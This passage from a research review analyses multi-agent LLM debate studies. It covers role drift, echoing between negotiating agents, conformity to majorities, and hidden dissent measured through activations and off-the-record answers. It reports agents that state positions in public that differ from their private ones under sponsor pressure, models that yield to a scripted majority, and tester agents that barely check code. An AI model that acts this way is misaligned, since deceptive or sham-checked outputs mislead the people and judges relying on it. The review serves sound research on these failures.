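| 55% | 27.5 | 9 | 36 | 99.5 |
| 70% | 35 | 6 | 24 | 83 |

At 40% the minority with the right answer grows, at 55% it stays roughly the same size, and at 70% it dies out. If agents never come to believe what they repeat, a is 0 and c* is 1, so the group can recover at any rate of withholding short of complete silence. If reconsidering leads to the wrong answer more often than the right one, g is negative and speaking up doesn't help.

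The threshold applies to groups that start out wrong. If enough agents begin with the right answer, the group can reach it even when c is above c*. The formula also assumes that each agent sees at least three others, since a single opponent is automatically the majority. It therefore doesn't apply to a strict and a lenient judge or to Yao's pairs.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated the three rates for nine language models by comparing what each agent told the group with what it answered when asked privately. A different private answer may reveal a hidden disagreement or only reflect the different prompt. They found that the benefit of discussion over the group's initial vote shrank as withholding rose above the threshold. The same pattern appeared in two of three other tests but was unclear in the third, where the estimated net correction was always negative. As expected, agents withheld less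 when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

In a follow-up with four models, the experimenters controlled withholding directly. Forcing every agent to conform nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Forcing every agent to speak its mind increased the benefit only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private. Their problems were with a and g. Models that reason before answering tended to adopt the majority's answer both privately and publicly, and they shared clues that supported their own answer while holding back clues that contradicted it. Switching off the reasoning increased the benefit of discussion.

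The model tracks only whether each statement is right and leaves out the clues. It underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start, because in the real discussions a group member sometimes revealed a decisive clue.

It also suggests one reason combative roles disappoint. An agent told to object regardless of what it thinks will rarely withhold dissent, which lowers c. But its objections are poor evidence of which answer is right, so the agents who reconsider may go wrong more often, which lowers g too. An instruction to speak up only when one really disagrees would lower c without this drawback. Mansuri and colleagues tested honest and cohesive instructions but not an assigned opponent, so the prediction about combative roles still needs to be tested.

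## Transcript studies: do models keep the roles they are given?

An assigned opponent can help a debate only if it actually opposes, and early experiments gave reasons to doubt that models do. In 2023, Guohao Li and colleagues documented "role flipping" in CAMEL, a framework in which two models talk through a task. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) looked for two faults in simulated conversations, role flipping and digression. More recent studies count such failures by comparing what each model wrote with the role in its prompt.

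### Scoring a role from a transcript

Measuring role fidelity requires a reader who doesn't know a model's assigned role to judge which role its text fits. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) does this for TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three advocates assess each statement. The critical advocate looks for weaknesses, the balanced one checks only whether the statement can be verified, and the charitable one looks for what is legitimate in it. A grader, Mistral Large, then classifies each advocate's reasoning as supporting the statement, undermining it or doing neither.

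Dietrich places the roles on a scale, with critical at −1, balanced at 0 and charitable at +1. Suppose the charitable advocate writes five texts, and the grader classifies three as charitable, one as balanced and one as critical.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Role fidelity | 3/5 | 60% |
| Expected Drift Distance: average number of steps from the assigned role | (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 | 0.6 |
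| Directional Drift Index: the same, with a sign for direction | (0 + 0 + 0 − 1 − 2)/5 | −0.6 |
| Role Drift Index: severity of the failures alone, from 0.5 to 1 | (1 + 2)/(2 × 2) | 0.75 |
| Entropy-based Role Stability: spread across the three roles, at most 1.10 | −Σ p ln p | 0.95 |

The directional index is useful for the balanced advocate but adds nothing for the charitable one, which can only drift in one direction. The entropy measures consistency, so a charitable advocate that attacked every statement would score 0, the same as one that defended every statement.

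### When the facts go against the role

Dietrich tested the charitable role on 30 English and 30 German statements, such as "the death penalty deters violent crime". Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large each received a fact-check report and wrote five assessments of every statement. The table shows the share of assessments that the grader classified as charitable.

| Statements | Fact-checker | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mistral Large |
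|---|---|---|---|
| English | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 67% |
| English | Perplexity | 45% | 59% |
| German | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 68% |
| German | Perplexity | 33% | 69% |

The published measures are enough to work out what the models did when they left the role. These are the figures for the first row:

| Grader's reading | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable | 58 (39%) | 96 (67%) |
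| Balanced | 35 (23%) | 33 (23%) |
| Critical | 57 (38%) | 15 (10%) |

Mistral and Claude retreated to the balanced role equally often and differed only in how often they switched to the opposite side, although Dietrich describes Mistral as abandoning the role and Claude as switching sides. The difference matters for a system like TRUST, because a charitable advocate that turns neutral leaves its side without an advocate, while one that turns critical also gives the opposing side a second one.

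The advocates also scored each statement's factual quality from −2 to +2, and these scores closely track the failures. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the critic.

| Factual score | Claude stayed charitable | Gemini stayed critical |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | No texts | 100% of 22 |
| −1 | 0% of 75 | 78% of 72 |
| 0 | 51% of 35 | 0% of 2 |
| +1 | 100% of 40 | 0% of 32 |
| +2 | No texts | 0% of 22 |

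All 57 of Claude's reversals came in texts that scored the statement −1. When the score was 0, Claude failed only by retreating to the balanced role.

Dietrich names two causes of models abandoning their roles. In the "Epistemic Floor Effect", a fact-check that contradicts the statement stops the model from defending it. In "Role-Prior Conflict", what the model learned in training stops it from attacking a claim it takes to be right. For example, Gemini was supposed to criticise the statement that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants, which many economists accept, but it supported the statement in two of five attempts. Dietrich treats both as forms of one mechanism, "Epistemic Role Override".

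The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The advocate wrote the text and chose the factual score in the same run, so a hostile text and a low score may reflect a single decision. Gemini also had a fact-check report when it played the critic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the report from that of prior knowledge. One way to separate them would be to give the advocates a false report on a true statement.

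Changing the fact-checker gives somewhat better evidence. Perplexity found an average of 2.5 contradictions per German statement, and Gemini found 1.3. Claude's fidelity on those statements was 15 points lower with Perplexity's reports than with Gemini's. This fits the proposed cause, but the other three comparisons between fact-checkers showed no significant difference. The significance tests also treated five attempts at one statement as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

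The prompt also affected whether models kept their roles. TRUST's original prompt told the advocates that the fact-check always takes precedence. Claude stayed charitable only 10% of the time under that prompt, partly because it was following this instruction. A revised prompt told the advocate to look for a valid core even in a statement that the fact-check contradicts, and all the charitable results in the tables above come from that version. Dietrich concludes that prompting can't remove the floor, but this conclusion rests on two prompts. With the revised prompt, Mistral stayed charitable in 31% of the English texts that scored a statement −1.

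Dietrich also argues that contradicting facts constrain the charitable role more than supporting facts constrain the critical one, and likens this to Karl Popper's view that one counterexample can refute a theory. Dietrich compares Claude's 0% fidelity in the charitable role with Gemini's 78% in the critical role, both at a factual score of −1. But a poor factual score makes the critic's job easier, so the matching comparison is with Gemini's fidelity at +1, which was also 0%.

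### A grader that marks its own work

Dietrich chose Mistral Large as the grader because it was not one of TRUST's advocates, but then also tested it as an advocate. Mistral therefore graded its own texts alongside Claude's, and its own came out 28 points better on the English statements. No human checked the grades, so any mistake by the grader counts as a change of role by the advocate.

Removing the models' names does not solve this problem. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of four model families had written anonymised political analyses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 70% of the time without examples and 99.6% after seeing 40 labelled ones. Llama-3.3-70B, in a small sample without examples, did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. The follow-up didn't test whether Mistral can recognise its own writing, or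 whether a grader that recognises its own writing scores it more generously. Mistral's lead may well be real, but a second grader and some human readings would make it much more credible.

A grader can also mistake a model's style for adherence to its role. GPT-5.2, the balanced advocate, had a fidelity of 89%, the highest in the original system. It wrote that claims were "not verifiable as stated" in nearly every text. The grader's instructions describe the balanced role as treating a statement as a question of verifiability, so this phrase may account for much of the score.

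### Arguing against one's own view

A model that won't defend a contradicted claim might still defend an opinion it doesn't share. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. To find each model's own view, they asked it each question five times and took the most common answer. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145 of 300. Four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, debated one another over three rounds, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

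In debates where both sides spoke at once, each of the four models argued both positions and was more persuasive when defending its own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, though they are unsure that this applies to language models. A simpler explanation is that the judge's own opinions influenced its decisions. Haiku chose the same side in 84.5% of the judgements on a given question, almost regardless of who was arguing. If it usually shares the debaters' opinions, the side they believe in will tend to win even when the arguments for it are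 no better. One could test this by measuring Haiku's views first and then looking only at the questions where it disagreed with the debaters.

The ratings suggest that models can argue energetically for a position they wouldn't choose. This eases the earlier worry that prompted debaters defend assigned answers half-heartedly, at least on questions where no fact-check contradicts the answer. The effect on a judge's accuracy can't be measured here, because these questions have no agreed answers.

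A model that chooses its own side may still argue against what it believes. Carro and colleagues described the judge to the models as likely to disagree with their view, although the real judge was told to stay objective. The models then often chose the side they expected the judge to favour, both in debate and in consultancy. Without the description, they rarely abandoned their own view. A consultant that knows the judge's opinions could therefore undermine open consultancy.

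### Is refusing to defend a falsehood a fault?

Whether a concession is a problem depends on what the role is for. If a debater assigned the wrong answer concedes, the judge will probably reach the right verdict, which is enough for a developer who only wants correct answers. But a researcher testing the judge against a determined liar learns nothing about how the judge would handle one. A concession can also do harm when the fact-check is wrong, because the debater who conceded was the one most likely to show the error.

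TRUST's charitable advocate can do its job without lying. The revised prompt tells it to acknowledge contradictions in its factual score and then look for a legitimate concern behind the statement. One of the statements is that electric vehicles are already carbon-neutral over their lifecycle compared with combustion cars. An honest advocate could reject "carbon-neutral" and still point out that electric cars usually produce lower lifetime emissions. Attacking the statement instead is a fault because the system is meant to show users several readings.

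An advocate that invented evidence would still get full marks for fidelity, because the grader checks only whether a text supports the statement. Anyone who trains or prompts models for fidelity should check the models' factual claims separately. Another option is to let the model decline the role openly, much as the critic in Elasky and colleagues' study could agree with the proposer. This makes it clear to the judge that nobody has argued for the other side.

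### Buyers who start selling

Models can also lose a role when the role doesn't conflict with the facts. In *Echoing*, a Salesforce study, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and scoring rule, and saw only its partner's messages. The researchers combined 22 versions of the customer with three sellers, for 66 pairings and more than 2,500 conversations.

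"Echoing" means that an agent abandons its role and takes on its partner's. In one conversation, the hotel's agent confirmed a room at $140 a night. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the customer, then confirmed the same booking back to the hotel and said it looked forward to welcoming its guest. In another, o3 was supposed to buy battery cells from a supplier that had none in its catalogue, but o3 wrote an offer to sell 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

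Rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the market.

| Customer model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% across the three markets |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supply contracts |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

These models are old, and GPT-5's low rate suggests that newer ones may do better. Reasoning before answering made little difference, however. The average rate was 32.8% for reasoning models and 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort did not lower it. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the customer, that it represented only the customer's interests did not fix the problem either.

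Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which Shekkizhar and colleagues link to the growing length of the conversation. But the conversations lasted only about nine turns, so the agents were also closing their deals around then. In several of the published examples, the customer agent slips out of its role while repeating a confirmation. The timing alone can't show whether the model had lost track of its instructions or was copying the usual exchange at the end of a sale.

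The study looked for echoing only in the 93% of conversations that ended successfully, so the echoing it found shows that agents can complete a task without keeping their roles. How echoing affected the deals is less clear. In one car sale, the dealer asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer, talking like a dealer, offered to include the camera for $35,000 in all, and the dealer accepted. The role reversal saved the customer $1,000. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the value of deals varied widely, but they don't compare deals with and without echoing.

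The grading was more careful than in the TRUST study. GPT-4o graded every conversation, and people who hadn't seen its verdicts checked a sample and agreed with it 91.1% of the time. The published percentages correspond to 90 checked conversations, although the paper gives the number as 150. People rejected 6 of the 45 conversations that GPT-4o had flagged and found echoing in 2 of the 45 it had passed. Correcting for these errors would lower the 32.8% for reasoning models to about 31%.

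Other graders gave different totals. On one shared sample, GPT-4o labeled 28% of conversations as echoing and GPT-4.1 labeled 46%, and two other models fell in between. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a hint that their rates are too low, but the human readings don't support that. Large differences between models, such as the one between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are probably more reliable than any exact rate.

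The most successful remedy made each agent state its role in a separate field before every message, and echoing fell to 9%. This figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models couldn't combine tools with the required format. Comparing it with the overall average exaggerates the improvement, because it leaves out the model that echoed most.

These agents mostly played buyers and sellers, so their echoing rates shouldn't be applied to debate. Chat models usually serve customers, so playing a buyer reverses their normal role, and the buyers echoed more often than the sellers. Debaters and critics explain and argue, which is closer to what these models normally do. Echoing was also rarer for most models in a test with doctors and patients, though Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 11.5% to 30%.

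The grader's question would also need to change, because a debater fails by conceding or by arguing its opponent's case, and neither looks like a customer welcoming a guest. A three-round debate ends before the average onset of echoing, but this offers little reassurance because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 slipped at around turns 3 and 4 when they slipped at all. Researchers would still need to read the transcripts, even when the task has ended successfully.

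### Whose words are whose

Some role changes may come from the software that connects the models. Chat models learn from transcripts that label the person's turns "user" and the model's turns "assistant", and they always write the next assistant turn. When two models talk, a program may keep one shared transcript with fixed labels and send it to both. Luo and Laban (2026) suggest in *SPASM* that this can make a model treat its partner's words as its own.

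Take a conversation between a client who wants help with money and a responder who listens.

| Message | Shared transcript | Relabelled for the client | Relabelled for the responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client asks how to simplify savings | User | Self | Partner |
| The responder suggests setting goals | Assistant | Partner | Self |

In the shared transcript, the responder's advice carries the label that the client model associates with its own earlier turns. If the client model continues in the responder's voice, it will start giving advice. In a transcript from Luo and Laban, one client message describes feeling overwhelmed by financial planning, and the client's next message is a question about whether the responder has thought about making a budget.

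Their remedy, Egocentric Context Projection, stores each speaker's name and relabels the history before each model writes, without changing the words or their order. Luo and Laban compared this with the shared transcript in all nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Human readers found echoing in 9% to 82% of the dialogues with a shared transcript, depending on the pairing, and in none of the relabelled ones. The shared-transcript rates were highest when GPT-4o-mini played the client, at 57% to 82%.

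This is a striking result for such a small change, but the zero is surprising given that two readers who labelled the same 200 conversations disagreed about 8% of them. Luo and Laban don't report whether the readers knew which version they were reading.

The model grader still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled dialogues. If the human readers were right, all of those flags were false alarms. Yet in the shared-transcript sample, 97% of the same grader's flags matched the human verdict. A grader that performs well when failures are common can therefore badly mislead a developer who is checking whether a remedy has made them rare.

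Relabelling did not keep the clients entirely in character. Luo and Laban also put questions to the clients during the conversation, outside the transcript, about their values, ways of coping and motives. They compared the answers with those from before the conversation by converting both to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculating

drift = 1 − cosine similarity

Drift is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Relabelling lowered average drift by 0.006 to 0.042, and the change in DeepSeek's answers about motives was not statistically significant. A model can therefore stop speaking as its partner and still drift from the character in its prompt.

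Mislabelled transcripts probably don't explain the Salesforce results. Shekkizhar and colleagues published the code for a failed remedy that searched each agent's history for its latest "assistant" message and added a reminder of its identity there. This only makes sense if each agent already saw its own turns labelled as its own, and many of them echoed anyway. (The reminders also leaked into the conversation, where one customer repeated its instructions to the hotel.)

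Luo and Laban offer two other explanations, which they haven't tested separately. Training may make every model tend to return to the helpful assistant role, which would fit the Salesforce finding that customers echoed more than sellers. Or one slip in the transcript may make the next more likely, until both agents talk in the same way. Relabelling would do little about the first cause, since it doesn't change the model's weights.

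Researchers should check the labels in a debate before concluding from a transcript that one debater persuaded the other, because any protocol that passes speeches between models can mislabel them. A debater that receives its opponent's speech under its own label is in effect told that it already holds the opposite view. Inspecting the exact input to each model before the debate begins takes very little effort.

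## Measurements of positions: do the models disagree, or only say so?

Even a correctly labelled transcript records only what each model wrote. A critic can object and then give the same answer as before, yet still have perfect role fidelity. A model can also concede in the transcript while its internal activations still represent the premise behind its original answer. Researchers can detect either case only by measuring each model's position separately from what it writes to the others.

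### Loud disagreement, steady answers

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured models' positions on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Two or three models answered alone and then replied to one another in turn. With each reply, a model also recorded how far it agreed with the previous message and which survey option it now chose. The other models saw only the reply. On each turn, the model received a friendly, hostile or neutral prompt. The friendly prompt instructed it to seek common ground, the hostile one instructed it to test every position and avoid easy agreement, and the neutral one had no instruction about tone.

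Qian measured the same debates at five layers.

| Layer | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agreement the model reported | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| B | Agreement an outside model found in the text, without seeing that report | Same rating in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C | Change of option since the model's previous turn (pairs only) | 4.1–5.2% of turns |
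| D | Probability of the chosen option, and endorsement of the earlier statement (two open models) | Option nearly unchanged, endorsement lower in one model |
| E | First option compared with last | Unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The instructions changed what the models wrote far more than which options they chose. The questions have no correct answers, so keeping an option is neither a success nor a failure. Qian did not test whether debate improved the answers.

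The low rates of change partly reflect how little the models had to argue about. Under the neutral prompt, they already reported strong agreement with 64.7–92.4% of the messages they received. Qian's figures for pairs can also be narrowed to turns that followed mild disagreement from the partner. (Strong disagreement appeared in only 9 of 7,797 replies.) After mild disagreement, the model's conclusion changed about 22% of the time when both members ran on the same model, 18% when they came from one family and 11% when they came from different families. Most of these changes came from models that reported strong agreement with the objection, while models that kept disagreeing almost never changed their conclusions.

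In an additional experiment, Qian privately told one member of a mixed-family pair to oppose its partner's central conclusion. The instructed model always complied, and the share of the partner's replies that reported mild disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. But the partner changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. This is the study's most useful result for protocols with an assigned opponent, because Qian reran the same debates with only that instruction added.

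In layer D, Qwen3.8-27B still gave its chosen option a probability of around 90% after an objection, but much of this apparent conviction may just be consistency with what it had already written. Before it answered, it gave that option only 45.9% on average, and the figure rose to 93.0% once its own answer was in the transcript. Its endorsement of its earlier reasoning was less rigid. When both sides were mildly disagreeing, it rated its earlier statement 5.81 out of 7 after reading the partner's argument and 6.74 after reading neutral filler.

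### Would the answer have changed anyway?

When a model changes its answer during a debate, the other models may not be the reason. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the possible causes by running three versions of the next step from the same starting point.

Suppose an agent first picks B, and its four peers pick B, C, C and D. The agent then reconsiders in three independent calls: one without the peers' answers, one with their answers, and one with their answers and reasons. If the agent switches to C after seeing the answers, Hao and colleagues attribute the change to the peers only if it kept B when it reconsidered alone.

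Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers analysed 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept it alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept it in both of those calls, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasons | 487 | 9.4% |
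| Kept it in all three calls | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

The 960 cases are 29.3% of those in which the agent kept its answer when alone. An observer who saw only the exchange of answers would have counted 2,436 changes, but in 55% of them the agent also changed its answer without any peers.

Even 29.3% may overstate the peers' influence. All five agents were GPT-4o, so the peers gave the answers that GPT-4o tends to give. An agent that sometimes answers B and sometimes C could keep B in the solo call and switch to C in the next call by chance. A second solo call for the agents that kept their answers would show how often this happens.

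Peer influence also did little to improve the group's accuracy. Among the 960 agents that followed their peers' answers, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 abandoned a right answer and 316 swapped one wrong answer for another. Among the 487 that changed their answers only after reading the reasons, 146 corrected a mistake and 166 abandoned a right answer. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning, but reading the reasoning took 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

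A plausible argument could persuade even when wrong. In another test, Hao and colleagues showed a model one peer's wrong answer, on questions they chose because GPT-4o seemed likely to be misled.

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% adopted it | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| General text that did not solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
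| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o is an old model, and its rates should not be applied to others. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its MMLU-Pro answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own.

### Yielding in words

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside models that had given in to a majority. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. A model that answers "Madrid" needs the premise "Spain", which nobody writes down. Three scripted peers then all say "Rome", and the model answers again. If it now says "Rome", the researchers check whether "Spain" is still represented in its activations. (This is their own illustration.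 Three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals, so the results come mostly from other questions, such as the country of a person's birth city.)

The researchers read the premise because an earlier attempt to read the answer had failed. In that test, which used multiple-choice letters, a coordinator told the model which letter to report, regardless of the model's own answer. The reading method never ranked the model's own letter first in 1,000 cases, even though the researchers knew what that letter was.

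Ni and Zou used a "Jacobian lens" to read the premise. The lens estimates how activity in a middle layer affects the model's final output, and uses that estimate to turn the activity into a ranking of the words the model is close to producing. The score is how often the original premise ranked among the top 100 tokens, minus how often an unrelated premise of the same kind did. A score of 0 means no sign of the original premise, and 1 is the maximum. The models had answered correctly before the peers spoke, and Ni and Zou ran the test both with that earlier answer in view and with it hidden.

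| Model | Gave in, answer in view | Premise score | Gave in, answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When the earlier answer was visible, the premise was detectable in three models but barely detectable in Llama. When it was hidden, the premise was detectable in all four, so a model can work out the premise from the question even while stating the majority's answer. Hiding the earlier answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in to the majority on 89% of questions instead of 8%. A protocol designer could easily overlook whether the earlier answer is visible, yet this may affect the result more than the wording of the roles.

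The scores depend on the cut-off. If the premise must rank among the top 10 tokens, the score with the answer in view falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. A low score also doesn't show that a model has changed its position. When a coordinator ordered the models to state a different premise, they did so almost every time, and the original premise scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the rest.

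A model may represent a premise without it affecting the answer, so Ni and Zou also tried artificially strengthening the premise in models that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of attempts, compared with 8% for an unrelated premise. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. Strengthening the premise had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although strengthening the original answer itself worked in all four models. The result is fairly convincing for the smaller Qwen model but weaker for the larger one, because Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results and the two confidence intervals meet.

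Ni and Zou tested whether counting these hidden positions instead of the stated ones would improve a group's decision, using free debates between three copies of each model. After the first exchange, stated votes were at least as accurate as hidden ones for every model, for example 76% against 71% for Qwen3.5-4B. One likely reason is that there was little hidden dissent to recover. On facts the models knew, Llama agents dropped a right answer for a peer's wrong one only 29 times, and agents of each other model did so between 2 and 6 times. With so few cases to correct, an imperfect reading of every vote can easily add more errors than it removes. Hidden votes did much better only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, when its stated accuracy collapsed for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

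### Public and off-the-record answers

Asking a model for a private answer is much easier than reading its activations. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss a promotion, the endorsement of a bill or the submission of a manuscript. On each turn, an agent gave a public answer and an off-the-record one that its partner never saw. No prompt told the agents to agree or to persuade anyone.

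Without extra context, the targeted agent's two answers supported different decisions 2.8% of the time. When the prompt made it advantageous to agree with the partner, for instance because the agent owed its position to a sponsor, the rate was 39.9%. When the extra context supported the agent's own role, the rate was 0.5%, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the increase. In one case, the agent supported a promotion in public but said privately that the evidence was insufficient and that it had supported the promotion out of regard for its sponsor.

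Among the ten models, the rate was over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also depended on the type of pressure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers differed 31% of the time when the pressure came from a past favour, but never when it came from a future benefit.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn that an agent's off-the-record answer should not be taken as its belief. The agent is playing a person with a career to protect, and a promise of confidentiality in the prompt is a cue for that character to confess doubts. Still, the experiment shows that changing the supposed audience can change a model's stated position even when the facts stay the same. A critic told that the proposer is its superior, or that they will work together again, might approve work that it would criticise in private.

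### Facts that drop out of the discussion

The discussion may also lose the evidence that a judge needs. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided ethical dilemmas and news stories into short factual statements and marked the ones that could change the verdict if left out. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned position. After each of three rounds, a model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

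The largest loss occurred when GPT-4.1 agents discussed news stories. By the third round, about 72% of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's message. The smallest loss for any model was about 22%. Discussion itself seems to cause much of the loss. GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the critical facts from the news stories when all the agents could read each other's messages, but only 19.2% when they wrote three rounds without interacting.

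A fact counts as "lost" here if it is absent from the latest messages. It may still appear earlier in the transcript, so the problem is much worse for a judge who reads only closing statements than for one who reads everything. The labels for critical facts are also uncertain, since human annotators agreed with them only about 77% of the time.

Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to preserve the facts, so agents can keep disagreeing after they have lost most of the evidence. Wan and colleagues also report that mixing models slows the loss. A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 35.7% for a team of three GPT versions. The mixed team probably did better because it included Gemini and Qwen, which drop fewer facts. Teams made up only of Gemini kept 62–65%, and teams made up only of Qwen kept 70–72%,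 both more than the mixed team.

### How much should an objection move a judge?

An objection is evidence that an answer is wrong only if the critic objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose 75 of a proposer's 100 answers are right, and a critic that is free to agree objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. On average, it makes 15 correct objections and 7.5 mistaken ones, so an objection lowers the chance that the answer is right from 75% to 33%.

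If a hostile instruction makes the same critic object to 90% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones, an answer it objects to still has a 73% chance of being right. A judge who gives that objection the same weight as one from the free critic will therefore reject many right answers. Qian's results suggest that instructions can easily cause such a shift, but they can't be used to estimate the real rates because the questions had no right answers.

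A second objection is much weaker evidence if the second critic has read the first objection. Two objections from free critics whose errors are independent would lower the chance that the answer is right to about 8%. If the second critic simply follows the first, the chance stays at 33%, the same as after one objection. Agreement is also weaker evidence when one critic has read the other. Mansuri and colleagues, who modelled withheld dissent, point out that discussion removes the independence that voting relies on.

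A judge can avoid some of this by collecting each model's answer before it reads the others', and by keeping those answers and the original facts with the transcript. The judge also needs to know what instructions the critic had, and how often a critic with those instructions objects to answers known to be right.

None of this matters much when the objection contains something the judge can check, such as the input n = 0 in the grid program. Qian recommends giving the models different information or tools instead of relying on differences in their behaviour. This should produce more objections that the judge can check, but Qian has not yet tested the idea.

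## Records of working systems

Software frameworks that divide a job among several agents log what each agent writes, so outsiders can use the logs to count what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,642 runs of seven open-source frameworks. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company in which some agents write code and others check it. The frameworks, mostly running models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks.

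Six experts read 150 logs, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and listed the kinds of failure they found. Three annotators then labelled 15 logs independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set using the finished list of 14 failures. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77.

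| Failure | Share of all failures labelled |
|---|---|
| Repeating a finished step | 15.7% |
| Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |

The shares of the 14 types of failure add up to 100%, so each is a percentage of all failures, not of runs. Agents may have disobeyed their roles in more than 1.5% of runs, because one run can contain several failures. This is one reason not to compare the 1.5% figure with the echoing rates of up to 70% in the Salesforce negotiations, which were percentages of conversations.

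The 1.5% figure is also unreliable. About one in six of the failures that o1 reported in the validation test did not match the human labels, and a few wrong labels can change such a small category a lot. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that model judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions.

The definition of disobedience matters more than either problem. It covers an agent that exceeds its responsibilities or behaves like another agent, such as a ChatDev product officer that ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. A tester that barely tests is still behaving like a tester, so its failure counts as poor checking rather than disobedience. Cemri and colleagues found many testers that were prompted to check thoroughly but only made sure that the code compiled or looked for leftover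 "TODO" notes. One chess program passed such a review despite bugs that made it unusable.

Two small changes to ChatDev raised its success rate. Giving the chief executive agent the final say added 9.4 percentage points, and a new check of the program against the overall goal added 15.6. The underlying model stayed the same, so this is one of the few before-and-after tests of a role in a complete system. But the main dataset has only 30 ChatDev runs on this set of tasks, and at that size the gains amount to about three and five more successful programs.

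Other frameworks may fail differently. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems in this dataset share an orchestrator and a workspace, and that failures such as losing the conversation history do not occur when each agent keeps its own context. Rare failures are also easy to miss. Pitre and colleagues sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 types, and samples of 200 runs missed about 8% of the types on average. Sycophancy and stubborn refusal to revise were among the rarest.

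### A verifier for mathematical proofs

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. Its developers reported all the results below, although they asked outside mathematicians to grade some of the answers.

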